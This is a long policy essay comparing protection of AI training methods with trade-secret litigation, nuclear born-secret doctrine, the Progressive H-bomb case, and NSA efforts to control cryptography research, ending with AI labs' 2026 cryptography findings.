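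In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away Li and others to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI runs its data centers. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the departing employees had done but not any misconduct by OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to amend it. Hiring a competitor's engineers is legal, so a company that sues over it has to show more than that the engineers had valuable knowledge.

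A company can also win a lawsuit and still get little protection abroad. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, sued Xtal, a Silicon Valley startup founded by one of its former engineers. ASML won over $800 million, according to Jensen's written testimony to Congress, *Protecting Our Edge*. But people linked to Xtal had already taken two million lines of code, and the Chinese government later supported a related company in China, DJEL, as one of its "little giants". ASML had trouble investigating DJEL in China and resorted to asking customers not to do business with it.

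| Defendant | Material at issue | Who stood to gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (criminal) | Google's chip designs and data-center software | His startup in China | Just under a year in prison; appeal pending |
| Anthony Levandowski (criminal) | Google's self-driving technology | Levandowski, later at Uber | 18-month sentence, then a pardon |
| Chenguang Gong (criminal) | Missile-detection technology | No foreign beneficiary in the charge he admitted | 46 months in prison |
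| Xtal (civil) | ASML's chipmaking software | Xtal and a related Chinese company | ASML won over $800 million |
| Xuechen Li (civil) | xAI's confidential files, as alleged | OpenAI, as alleged | Temporary limits on his work in 2025 |
| OpenAI (civil) | xAI's source code and data-center knowledge, as alleged | OpenAI, as alleged | Dismissed in February 2026, with permission to amend |

Detection depended partly on luck. Google examined Ding's old uploads only after hearing about his talk in Beijing. In the Levandowski case, Google's sister company Waymo said in a 2017 complaint that a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. xAI said it found Li's copying in its security logs, but only after he had resigned.

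### What court cases leave out

These cases cannot show how often labs lose their methods. A case begins only if the owner notices the theft and decides to act, and thefts of many files are the easiest to notice. Ding uploaded more than a thousand documents under his own name and then advertised his plans at a public event. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and a trained spy would presumably have been harder to detect.

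Almost none of the known cases involve ideas that employees carried away in memory, partly because a new employer can say that its own staff thought of them. A lab that suspects its ideas were taken may still not want to sue. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that companies can own trade secrets in algorithms they do not understand, but that they would have to learn how such an algorithm works and describe it before they could enforce their rights. A lab that sued would therefore have to explain its secret to the court and the defendant. Courts can order the parties to keep the information confidential, but the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, dismissed such an order as "just a promise".

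State espionage is also largely missing from these cases. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a lab may leave no suspect American police can arrest, and officials who know of the operation may stay silent to protect their sources. The lack of a surviving espionage conviction in the Ding case is therefore poor evidence that China has not stolen AI methods. The cases also don't show that China takes everything.

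### Would classification have done better?

Classification would probably have stopped Ding, mostly because of his nationality. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, so a Chinese national would not have seen the documents. A citizen with the same intent would still have found the theft much harder, because a classified network has no connection to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors would also have had an easier case, because removing classified documents and keeping them without authorization can be a crime even if nobody abroad benefits. They would not have needed to show when Ding first thought of working with the Chinese state.

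But Google could have caught him without classification. It had the logs, and checking them for employees who uploaded hundreds of confidential files to personal accounts would have found him in 2022. RAND puts monitoring for unusual behavior at its third security level and clearances at its fifth. Classification also might not have led to a longer sentence. The theft convictions alone allowed up to 70 years in prison if the terms ran one after another, and the judge sentenced him to less than one year.

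Classifying these documents would also have made Google's data centers harder to staff. Google leases such data centers to other companies and needs many engineers to keep them running. If every design document had been classified, each of those engineers would have needed a clearance, and the foreign engineers would have had to leave.

The disputes between American companies are even weaker evidence for classification. If Li took files to OpenAI, xAI lost an advantage without the country losing one. Under a system meant to protect the American lead, both labs would presumably have cleared staff, and the government would have little reason to care which of them knew the method. Classification might have kept Li or Levandowski from copying files to a personal device, but so might a work computer that blocks such transfers.

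Gong transferred thousands of files even though his employer was already working on technology for the government. He admitted stealing trade secrets, not classified documents, so his case does not directly test classification, but it suggests that serving a military customer is not enough to make a company's computers secure. The United States could not readily have classified the commercial software of ASML, a Dutch company, and ASML could hardly have sold classified software to chipmakers around the world.

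These cases support better monitoring inside companies more than they support classification. Ding's case is the exception, but even there classification would have helped largely by excluding foreigners and keeping documents off ordinary networks, and a company could do both to some extent without making its methods state secrets. The cases don't test whether classification would protect ideas that employees remember.

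### The May 2025 hearing on AI trade secrets

Congress has heard several proposals for stronger protection that do not involve classification. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 7, 2025, Christopher Mohr, who represented the software industry, told members, "Legal rights are not the problem" (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). In his view, the United States already had good trade-secret law but lacked a way to make China respect it.

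Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former member of OpenAI's board, included algorithmic secrets among the things that most need protection. She said the government had equally critical interests in keeping the labs' secrets safe and in knowing what the labs were building. In the written version, published by CSET, she argues that these interests need not conflict. The public mostly needs to know about a model's risks, its goals and the company's safety practices, which a lab can disclose without revealing how it trains models. Where disclosure would reveal secrets, the lab could share the information with the government through secure channels or show it to independent auditors on its own premises.

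Toner wanted Congress to fund more security cooperation between the government and the labs and to invest in highly secure data centers. She also suggested protecting labs from antitrust law when they work together on security, and passing a law to make it easier for them to vet and monitor staff intensively. Easier vetting and monitoring is especially relevant to the Ding case, but it would do little against a researcher who passes every check and later discloses what they know.

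Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further, proposing that Congress make it a crime to deliberately distill a model in violation of its terms of service, because current law gives the model's owner little beyond a claim for breach of contract. He also proposed treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack. He argued that defense alone would not deter China, and was willing to consider covert action in the most extreme cases, including feeding thieves corrupted data.

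A law against distillation would face the same problem as ASML's victory, because an American court cannot easily punish a company in China. It would also address only part of the threat. Updating her testimony for the Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but considered distillation far from the only reason they kept up or the only threat to the labs' intellectual property.

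Later witnesses have focused on counterintelligence. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One (2026). In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argued that much of the country's most sensitive technology had moved from government laboratories to private companies, and that the security agencies should also turn their attention to those companies.

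Jensen also wants intelligence agencies to declassify evidence of Chinese theft where they can, so that American and allied prosecutors can use it in court. This could help with cases of state-backed theft, which now rarely reach a judge, though the agencies would sometimes have to reveal how they learned of the theft.

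## Nuclear secrecy and the born-secret doctrine

Trade-secret law punishes theft but leaves owners free to publish. People who want stronger protection for AI methods usually look to nuclear secrecy as a model. American physicists began withholding ideas about the bomb from publication in 1940. Since 1946, the US government has claimed control over nuclear ideas even when private citizens think of them, which is known as the born-secret doctrine. Few countries have the bomb, but it is hard to tell whether secrecy is the reason, because governments also guarded uranium and plutonium.

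### The physicists who stopped publishing

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began in February 1939 to ask colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. According to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, most American and British researchers in the field were willing to submit papers to a journal to establish who made a discovery first, and ask the editors to delay publication. The plan failed that year, partly because Szilard's group could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and partly because the Americans did not all agree that it was necessary.

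The US government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. The committee would send sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them under their original dates, so that scientists would not lose credit by delaying publication.

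One of the withheld papers reported a measurement of graphite that Aschenbrenner considers decisive, since German scientists got theirs wrong and turned to heavy water. Quist writes that the Germans never obtained enough heavy water for key experiments, but says only that their program "might have been significantly different" if they had learned of the American result. A second withheld paper, by L. A. Turner of Princeton, described how to make plutonium in a reactor, which was in some respects an easier route to a bomb than enriching uranium.

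But a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed the silence. Early in 1942 he looked through the foreign journals and found that Fermi, Szilard and other leading names had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans had made their nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb. By October, Igor Kurchatov had agreed to lead a Soviet project. The historian David Holloway, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), writes that the Americans had "unwittingly alerted" Soviet scientists. An AI lab that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would give its rivals a similar clue, although a lab that publishes almost nothing reveals less.

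### The Manhattan Project and its spies

Civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization before the Army, which became famous for it, took over the bomb project in June 1942. The National Defense Research Committee, which organized military research from 1940, adopted it to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought that such strictness had been unnecessary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, applied compartmentalization everywhere. Quist reports that this delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

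Wartime secrecy kept the Manhattan Project from the public but not from the Soviet Union. On the day before Hiroshima, most Americans did not know their government was building an atomic bomb, and only about twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets details of the bomb. *born secret heavy burden of bomb* (2021), a reposted review of a history of nuclear secrecy, describes his case as the popular idea of a nuclear leak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and nobody can say exactly how much later the test would have come without the spies. The secrecy rules mostly excluded people who could never have built a bomb, but they failed to keep information from a state that was able to build one.

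The government released a good deal of information as soon as the bombs had fallen. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first disclosure, because it showed that a uranium bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because it showed the same for plutonium. The third came on August 11, 1945, two days after Nagasaki, when the government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth.

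The account left out how to construct a bomb. Smyth and a colleague had written rules for what it could include. They asked whether a fact was important for understanding the project or useful to scientists, and whether competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it. They also asked whether a team of 15, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. An official could ask this last question about an AI method. The method behind OpenAI's o1 would be a borderline case, because DeepSeek matched the model within months but used far more computing power than a college has.

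Groves then asked seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, for a longer-term policy. In November 1945 they answered that close control of much scientific information was probably sensible if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it "would weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. In August 1946 four senior reviewers went further, writing that the facts of nature could not stay classified for long and that trying to keep them classified for even a year or two was bad for the country. These men were scientists and wanted science to be open, but they also knew the secrets better than almost anyone.

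### How the law made ideas secret from birth

Congress was less willing to publish. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and allowed restrictions only on related technical information. His committee could not draw a workable line between the two. While it was trying, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and the committee moved toward tighter control.

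The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly all information about atomic weapons and nuclear energy into a single category, Restricted Data, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. The 1954 Act, which is still in force, named weapon design explicitly and made smaller changes to the wording. Neither Act contains the phrase "born secret" or states whether the category includes ideas from people with no connection to the government. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Physics World, writes only that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that it covered such ideas. In a study of the doctrine for the House Committee on Government Operations, Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, found that the Commission had adopted it as a working assumption without ever using the term "born secret".

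Information can leave the category in three ways:

- The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers, can declassify it. The 1946 Act allowed this only if publication would not harm national defense and security, which was very hard to establish. The 1954 Act allows it if there is no "undue risk". The Defense Department must agree if the information is mainly about the military use of weapons, and the president settles any dispute.
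- The two departments can move information about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information is still classified, but soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance.
- The Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies can move information about other countries' nuclear programs into the ordinary classification system.

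All three require someone to act, and the first reviewers faced hundreds of thousands of wartime documents. By the end of 1946 they had declassified about 500. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released nuclear information on a scale that Secrecy News (2021) calls startling and unprecedented, but it judges the lasting effect limited. It adds that there was some secret material that none of the groups pressing for openness wanted. Much of the classified technical data either has little relevance to policy or history or is information that everyone agrees should stay secret.

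The doctrine is less absolute in practice than its name suggests. *Cliffipedia's Born secret*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes Quist's joke that information about separating uranium isotopes becomes secret at "adolescence" rather than at birth. Research on isotope separation can stay unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities of nuclear material.

### When private companies reached the same ideas

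For most of the 1950s the Commission did not have to test its claim over private ideas, because nearly everyone who worked with Restricted Data did so under a government contract or access agreement. When the physicist Hans Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950, the Commission asked the magazine to cut several sentences. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

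In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Commission feared that centrifuges would make bomb material cheaper and let a country produce it in small plants that were easy to hide. It could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the research that made centrifuges attractive, and American companies would have fallen behind. It let the companies work under access permits that came with security rules. By 1964 the government's own contractors were well ahead of the companies, and the Commission's staff proposed cutting off the companies' access to its data. Later in the decade the Commission asked four companies to stop their research, and all four did.

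The Commission also tried to put its authority over private research into a regulation, Part 26, but Hewlett describes how the effort failed. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer, Wayne Barrett, doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. The New York City Bar Association called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights. When the staff wrote narrower definitions in response, colleagues complained that these would leave some secrets unprotected. The commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study in January 1969 and never issued the rule.

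Later that year they had to deal with KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to produce energy by firing lasers at pellets of fusion fuel. The physicist behind the idea, Keith Brueckner, had worked on nuclear weapons. According to Scienceline, officials ordered him and the company's founder, Keeve Siegel, to suspend the work at once in October 1969. The government thought that the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb and that Brueckner was profiting from what he had learned as a contractor. KMS faced legal threats, blocked patents and mounting debt. Without Part 26, the Commission returned to negotiating contracts that paid companies nothing but gave the Commission a legal basis for controlling their results.

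Wellerstein told Inverse, for its *history of nuclear fusion*, that Brueckner's patent filings led the government to declassify some of its own early laser-fusion research in the 1970s. KMS's fusion business collapsed after achieving much less than Brueckner had promised, so it is unclear whether secrecy delayed a useful technology or only an overoptimistic one. Wellerstein's book shows that the line between safe and dangerous knowledge was unstable in practice, according to Physics Today's *the conundrums of atomic secrecy*.

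The government still claims this power but has seldom used it formally. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared that some privately generated information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. In its review of Wellerstein's book, the Federation of American Scientists calls this the most recent such case.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design gave. It asked physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public sources. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth country with nuclear weapons, and analysts worried about which would be the fifth, sixth or "Nth".

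David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them the following March. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) explains how the laboratory kept them from learning its secrets by accident. When they wanted an experiment or a difficult calculation, they wrote to a committee of weapons experts, which answered in writing as if it were the small country's technical staff. They could not discuss their ideas with the experts in person, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track.

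They chose to design a plutonium bomb, partly because it was a harder and more interesting problem. They thought they would have finished a simple uranium bomb, the type used on Hiroshima, much sooner. They completed their first full design in December 1965 and their final one a year later, after three person-years of work. The experiment formally ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", meaning an explosion roughly the size of Hiroshima's.

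Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. But the experiment also made their task harder, since a real team could have argued over its ideas with colleagues and tested the parts as it went along.

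Nobody built the bomb, and a country needs more than a design. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, summarizes the laboratory's estimates that a plutonium reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million, and that running them would have taken several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. A country would also have needed practical skill that is hard to acquire from documents. The Archive considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, to be the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation. That barrier would have stopped the three beginners, although secrecy did not.

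The government still tried to keep the details secret. Anything the three designed was secret from birth, and the Department of Energy's reviewers have removed even the list of public books and articles they used. Although the sources were public, a list of the right ones would save another team a good deal of searching. The Archive campaigns for declassification and has appealed some of the deletions, but it finds it hard to fault the view that design information deserves special protection.

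### The *Progressive* case

The born-secret doctrine had its main court test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland for an article about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading public documents, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials and scientists, then worked out how he thought a hydrogen bomb was built. His article was titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It ...".

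The editors sent drafts to several reviewers. One passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to publish and then gave the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that the article contained secret Restricted Data, and on March 8 the government asked a federal court in Milwaukee to stop publication.

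Government lawyers argued that it made no difference where Morland's ideas had come from, and they did not accuse him of stealing documents or seeing classified ones. They said that information about weapon design was secret from birth, even if it was Morland's own work, and that harmless facts scattered across public sources could become dangerous when combined. The magazine answered that anyone diligent could find the same information, that the Act forbade "communicating" Restricted Data but did not mention publishing it, and that a law so broad was unconstitutional.

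Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland needed to pick out the relevant facts. He read "communicates" to include publishing in a magazine.

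Warren also had to explain why the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. He considered that material mainly historical and more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger the country. He compared Morland's technical details to wartime troop movements, one of the few things courts had said the government might stop a newspaper from printing. He wrote that most judges would choose survival over free speech if they had to choose between them.

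Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had reviewed a draft thought the danger was much smaller. Their account, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), reports that the article contained serious technical errors and none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a working bomb needs. A country that started from it would still have needed a multibillion-dollar program, and any competent group in such a program would have thought of the same ideas. The four were not neutral, since they had given testimony and technical advice to the defense. But one of them, George Stanford, told the magazine at the time that the article might take away some of the bomb's mystique and encourage research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

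The case ended before a higher court could rule. An amateur enthusiast, Chuck Hansen, had written an 18-page letter arguing that government scientists had long ago published the same concepts, and sent it to members of Congress and several newspapers. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and the Justice Department tried to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On September 16, 1979, another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in full. Because essentially the same information was now public, the government dropped its lawsuit, and *The Progressive* published its article about six months late. A year later the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

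Warren never expressly ruled on whether information can be born secret, though his decision could imply that he accepted the idea. No appeals court ruled on the question in this case, so it remains largely open whether the government could apply such a doctrine to AI. The answer also depends on the legal test for prior restraints.

The Progressive case is useful evidence of how the doctrine works in practice. In 1980 Department of Energy officials told Congress that the law had been effective because the court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that it had failed to suppress the information. He asked whether the threat of the law was the real weapon, and the department's deputy general counsel conceded that this "may very well be true". Such a threat can work on a company that wants government contracts or a scientist at a government laboratory, but it did not stop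 everyone who received Hansen's letter from publishing it.

By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland was broadly right. It had previously refused to comment on articles like his, but to win the injunction it filed a statement in which the Secretary of Defense said the article correctly described the general principles of a hydrogen bomb. Anyone who tried to suppress an outsider's guess about an AI training method would face the same difficulty. A lab can ignore a blog post that happens to describe its best technique, but a government order to delete the post would show competitors that it was worth reading.

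### How AI methods compare with nuclear secrets

In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that produced it, so most nuclear secrets came from work that the state had paid for. Secrecy over private ideas was a small extension of this system and its weakest part. With AI it would be nearly the whole system, because companies do most of the research with their own money. A few large companies may still cooperate, even if the government's legal position is doubtful. The centrifuge companies gave up their research when the Commission asked, and three AI labs reportedly paused their code-breaking work in 2026 at the NSA's request. Thousands of academics and independent programmers are less likely to cooperate.

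Commercial pressure weakened nuclear secrecy early. By 1953, companies hoping to build power reactors were asking for the Commission's data, and the 1954 Act gave them access under security rules, years before nuclear power was an important industry. AI labs already earn their income from products that contain their methods. Customers can see what those products do, and competitors can learn from them. An AI company that withheld its best models would give up much of its revenue, whereas a bomb keeps its value in storage.

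Szilard needed the agreement of only a small group of physicists in a few friendly countries, and getting it took him more than a year. A comparable agreement on AI would have to include Chinese labs, which often publish their methods. Secrecy looks easier within a single company. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people needed to know the essentials of a given breakthrough, far fewer than worked on the bomb. But many workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, and the country was at war. AI researchers generally understand their own work and can take that knowledge to a competitor at short notice.

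Nuclear secrets also keep their value for much longer than AI secrets. A bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city, so there is still a reason to protect that design eighty years later. Most AI training methods from 2020 are now public or obsolete. The Commission spent about five years on Part 26 without finishing it, and an AI secret worth a few months' lead would have lost its value well before then. Hewlett made a similar distinction within nuclear technology, describing trade secrets about power reactors as "a wasting asset" whose loss would not seriously threaten the country. Methods that make AI training cheaper resemble those reactor secrets, while a technique that helped a small group make a biological weapon would be more like a bomb design.

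Congress could define nuclear information by subject, as information about weapons, fissile material and nuclear energy, although lasers and centrifuges were borderline cases. A law on AI would have no such boundary, because the same training method can improve a model's medical advice, its programming and its knowledge of explosives. The "adolescence" rule for isotope research might be a better guide than the born-secret doctrine. Under a similar rule for AI, a method could stay unclassified until tests showed that it had a dangerous effect. But some of the most valuable methods look ordinary in small experiments, so researchers might publish them before anyone had run a test that could reveal the danger.

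### Whether chips play the part of plutonium

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. They suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped indirectly, noting that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, that nine states have them, and that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group obtaining one. But the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain much of this by itself, and so could treaties and the fear of retaliation. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy about basic bomb design contributed less than the scarcity of these materials.

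The comparison between chips and plutonium has some merit. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A small country that stole a training method but had no chips would be in much the same position as Dobson and Selden, who had a good design but no plutonium. If the comparison holds, it supports controlling chips more than classifying research. Supporters of secrecy can reply that China already has many chips, so what it lacks may be knowledge. That would put China in the position of the Soviet Union in the 1940s, which had the resources to build a bomb and used spies to get past American secrecy.

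Chips are also much harder to control than plutonium. Companies and universities use them for ordinary purposes, and customers can rent them over the internet without possessing them. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, but a trained model is a file, and someone who copies it does not need the chips that trained it.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A clever bomb design needs less plutonium, but physics limits how far the amount can fall, and no comparable limit is known for AI. Several studies estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. Chip controls that stop a country from building a model now might therefore not stop it from building the same model later.

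A more efficient training method resembles the gas centrifuge more than a bomb design, because the centrifuge promised to make enriched uranium cheaper and its production easier to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission's concern about centrifuges is probably the best nuclear precedent for protecting such methods. The Commission could persuade four American companies to stop their research, but it had no such power over the European companies whose work had made the centrifuge attractive.

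## Government control of cryptography research from 1977 to 2026

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is the closest precedent for secrecy about AI methods because it is mostly mathematics and people outside government have done much of it since the 1970s. A country that wanted gas centrifuges, by contrast, still had to build a factory. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried several times between 1977 and 1999 to control private work on cryptography, without lasting success. It tried again in 2026, after AI companies reported that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet.

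### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA had very little domestic competition in cryptography until the mid-1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method called RSA.

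In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a conference that autumn. He warned that academics who discussed their cryptography research might face prosecution under the export laws. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a few months. At the conference, Hellman presented two students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. No prosecution followed. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, according to the 1980 report of the House Committee on Government Operations.

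The NSA acted officially in 1978, when it had the Patent Office impose secrecy orders on two inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners had invented a device that scrambled radio conversations. The inventors risked up to two years in prison if they disclosed their ideas.

Davida's case reached the newspapers, and the NSA withdrew the order in June. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the journal *Science* that the order had been a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it even though the material had already appeared in the open literature, and the agency had no internal way to challenge them. Inman said he had personally approved the order on Nicolai's scrambler because the reviewers disagreed about it and he preferred to "err on the side of national security".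 The NSA withdrew that order in October, after the inventors fought it publicly.

Inman thought Davida's supporters were wrong to complain about academic freedom, because Davida could have published in a journal without any question of a secrecy order. This was a strange defense of the system, since the law let the government silence an inventor who applied for a patent but not one who published the same idea.

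### What the House committee found in 1980

Inman told *Science* that the government had no power over private cryptography beyond the patent and export laws. He indicated that the NSA would like authority over private ideas, similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act.

The agency also tried to gain influence by paying for research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, began sending the NSA all its cryptography proposals for review. In August 1980 an NSF official called Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. This was apparently the first time the foundation had refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to merit. Inman called him the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund the work instead.

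Adleman said he would not accept the NSA's money because he did not know what would happen if it wanted to classify his work and he refused. Rivest worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography so far that it affected basic computer science. The committee thought the correspondence between the agencies left "little doubt about NSA's intentions".

The committee also criticized secrecy orders in general. A military board had requested more than 41,000 of them in 40 years, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. The committee called inventors' right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had settled few of them promptly.

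Some secrecy orders lasted longer than they were needed. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the manufacturer's patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

The committee recorded a reasonable argument for protecting a method more strictly than the product made with it. In 1950 the Navy's patent lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of a special ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that the patent application contained "the complete story". Many AI models are likewise hard to reproduce without knowing how they were made. But the Navy later developed another paint for the same purpose, advertised it for commercial licensing, and never put it under a secrecy order.

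### Voluntary review in the 1980s

By 1980 the NSA and the universities were looking for a compromise. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university officials. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary pre-publication review.

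An author would send the NSA a copy of a cryptography paper at about the time they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply quickly, and if it wanted changes or a delay, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for its opinion. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish the paper unchanged after this review.

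Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that open research was harmful and that restraint would make it harder for the country to protect its data.

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes. Nobody formally ended the arrangement, but it mattered less as the field grew. Regular research conferences began in California in 1981 and in Europe in 1982, and foreign authors had no reason to submit their work to the NSA. In 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on an identification method that three Israeli researchers had already presented in public. The government soon withdrew the order.

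In 1989, the NSA failed to keep a paper from being published because people outside the company that submitted it had a copy. Xerox had submitted the paper, which was by its researcher Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's students at the time of the Meyer letter. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

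The voluntary system gave the NSA an early look at some American research and probably reduced the hostility on both sides, but it could not reliably stop a paper that worried the agency from spreading.

### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had more power over encryption products than over research papers. At the start of the 1990s it still treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. Companies could easily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer network to try them all. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to break a message encrypted with a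 40-bit key.

The controls were also hard to apply to software that anyone could copy. After Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad in 1991, prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the "Clipper Chip", which would encrypt communications but let the government obtain the keys with authorization. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Technology companies and security researchers opposed it, and the administration eventually gave it up.

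American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors whose encryption was just as good. The government also began to lose in court, most notably in Bernstein's case, where judges treated source code as speech. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would let companies export most encryption products after a one-time review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

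The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption for several years, which is what an agency that intercepts communications would have wanted. But they also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick them into using it.

### The pauses of 2026

The labs' AI research on cryptography began fairly openly. According to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, though the weaknesses did not endanger systems in use. Anthropic was also talking privately with the government.

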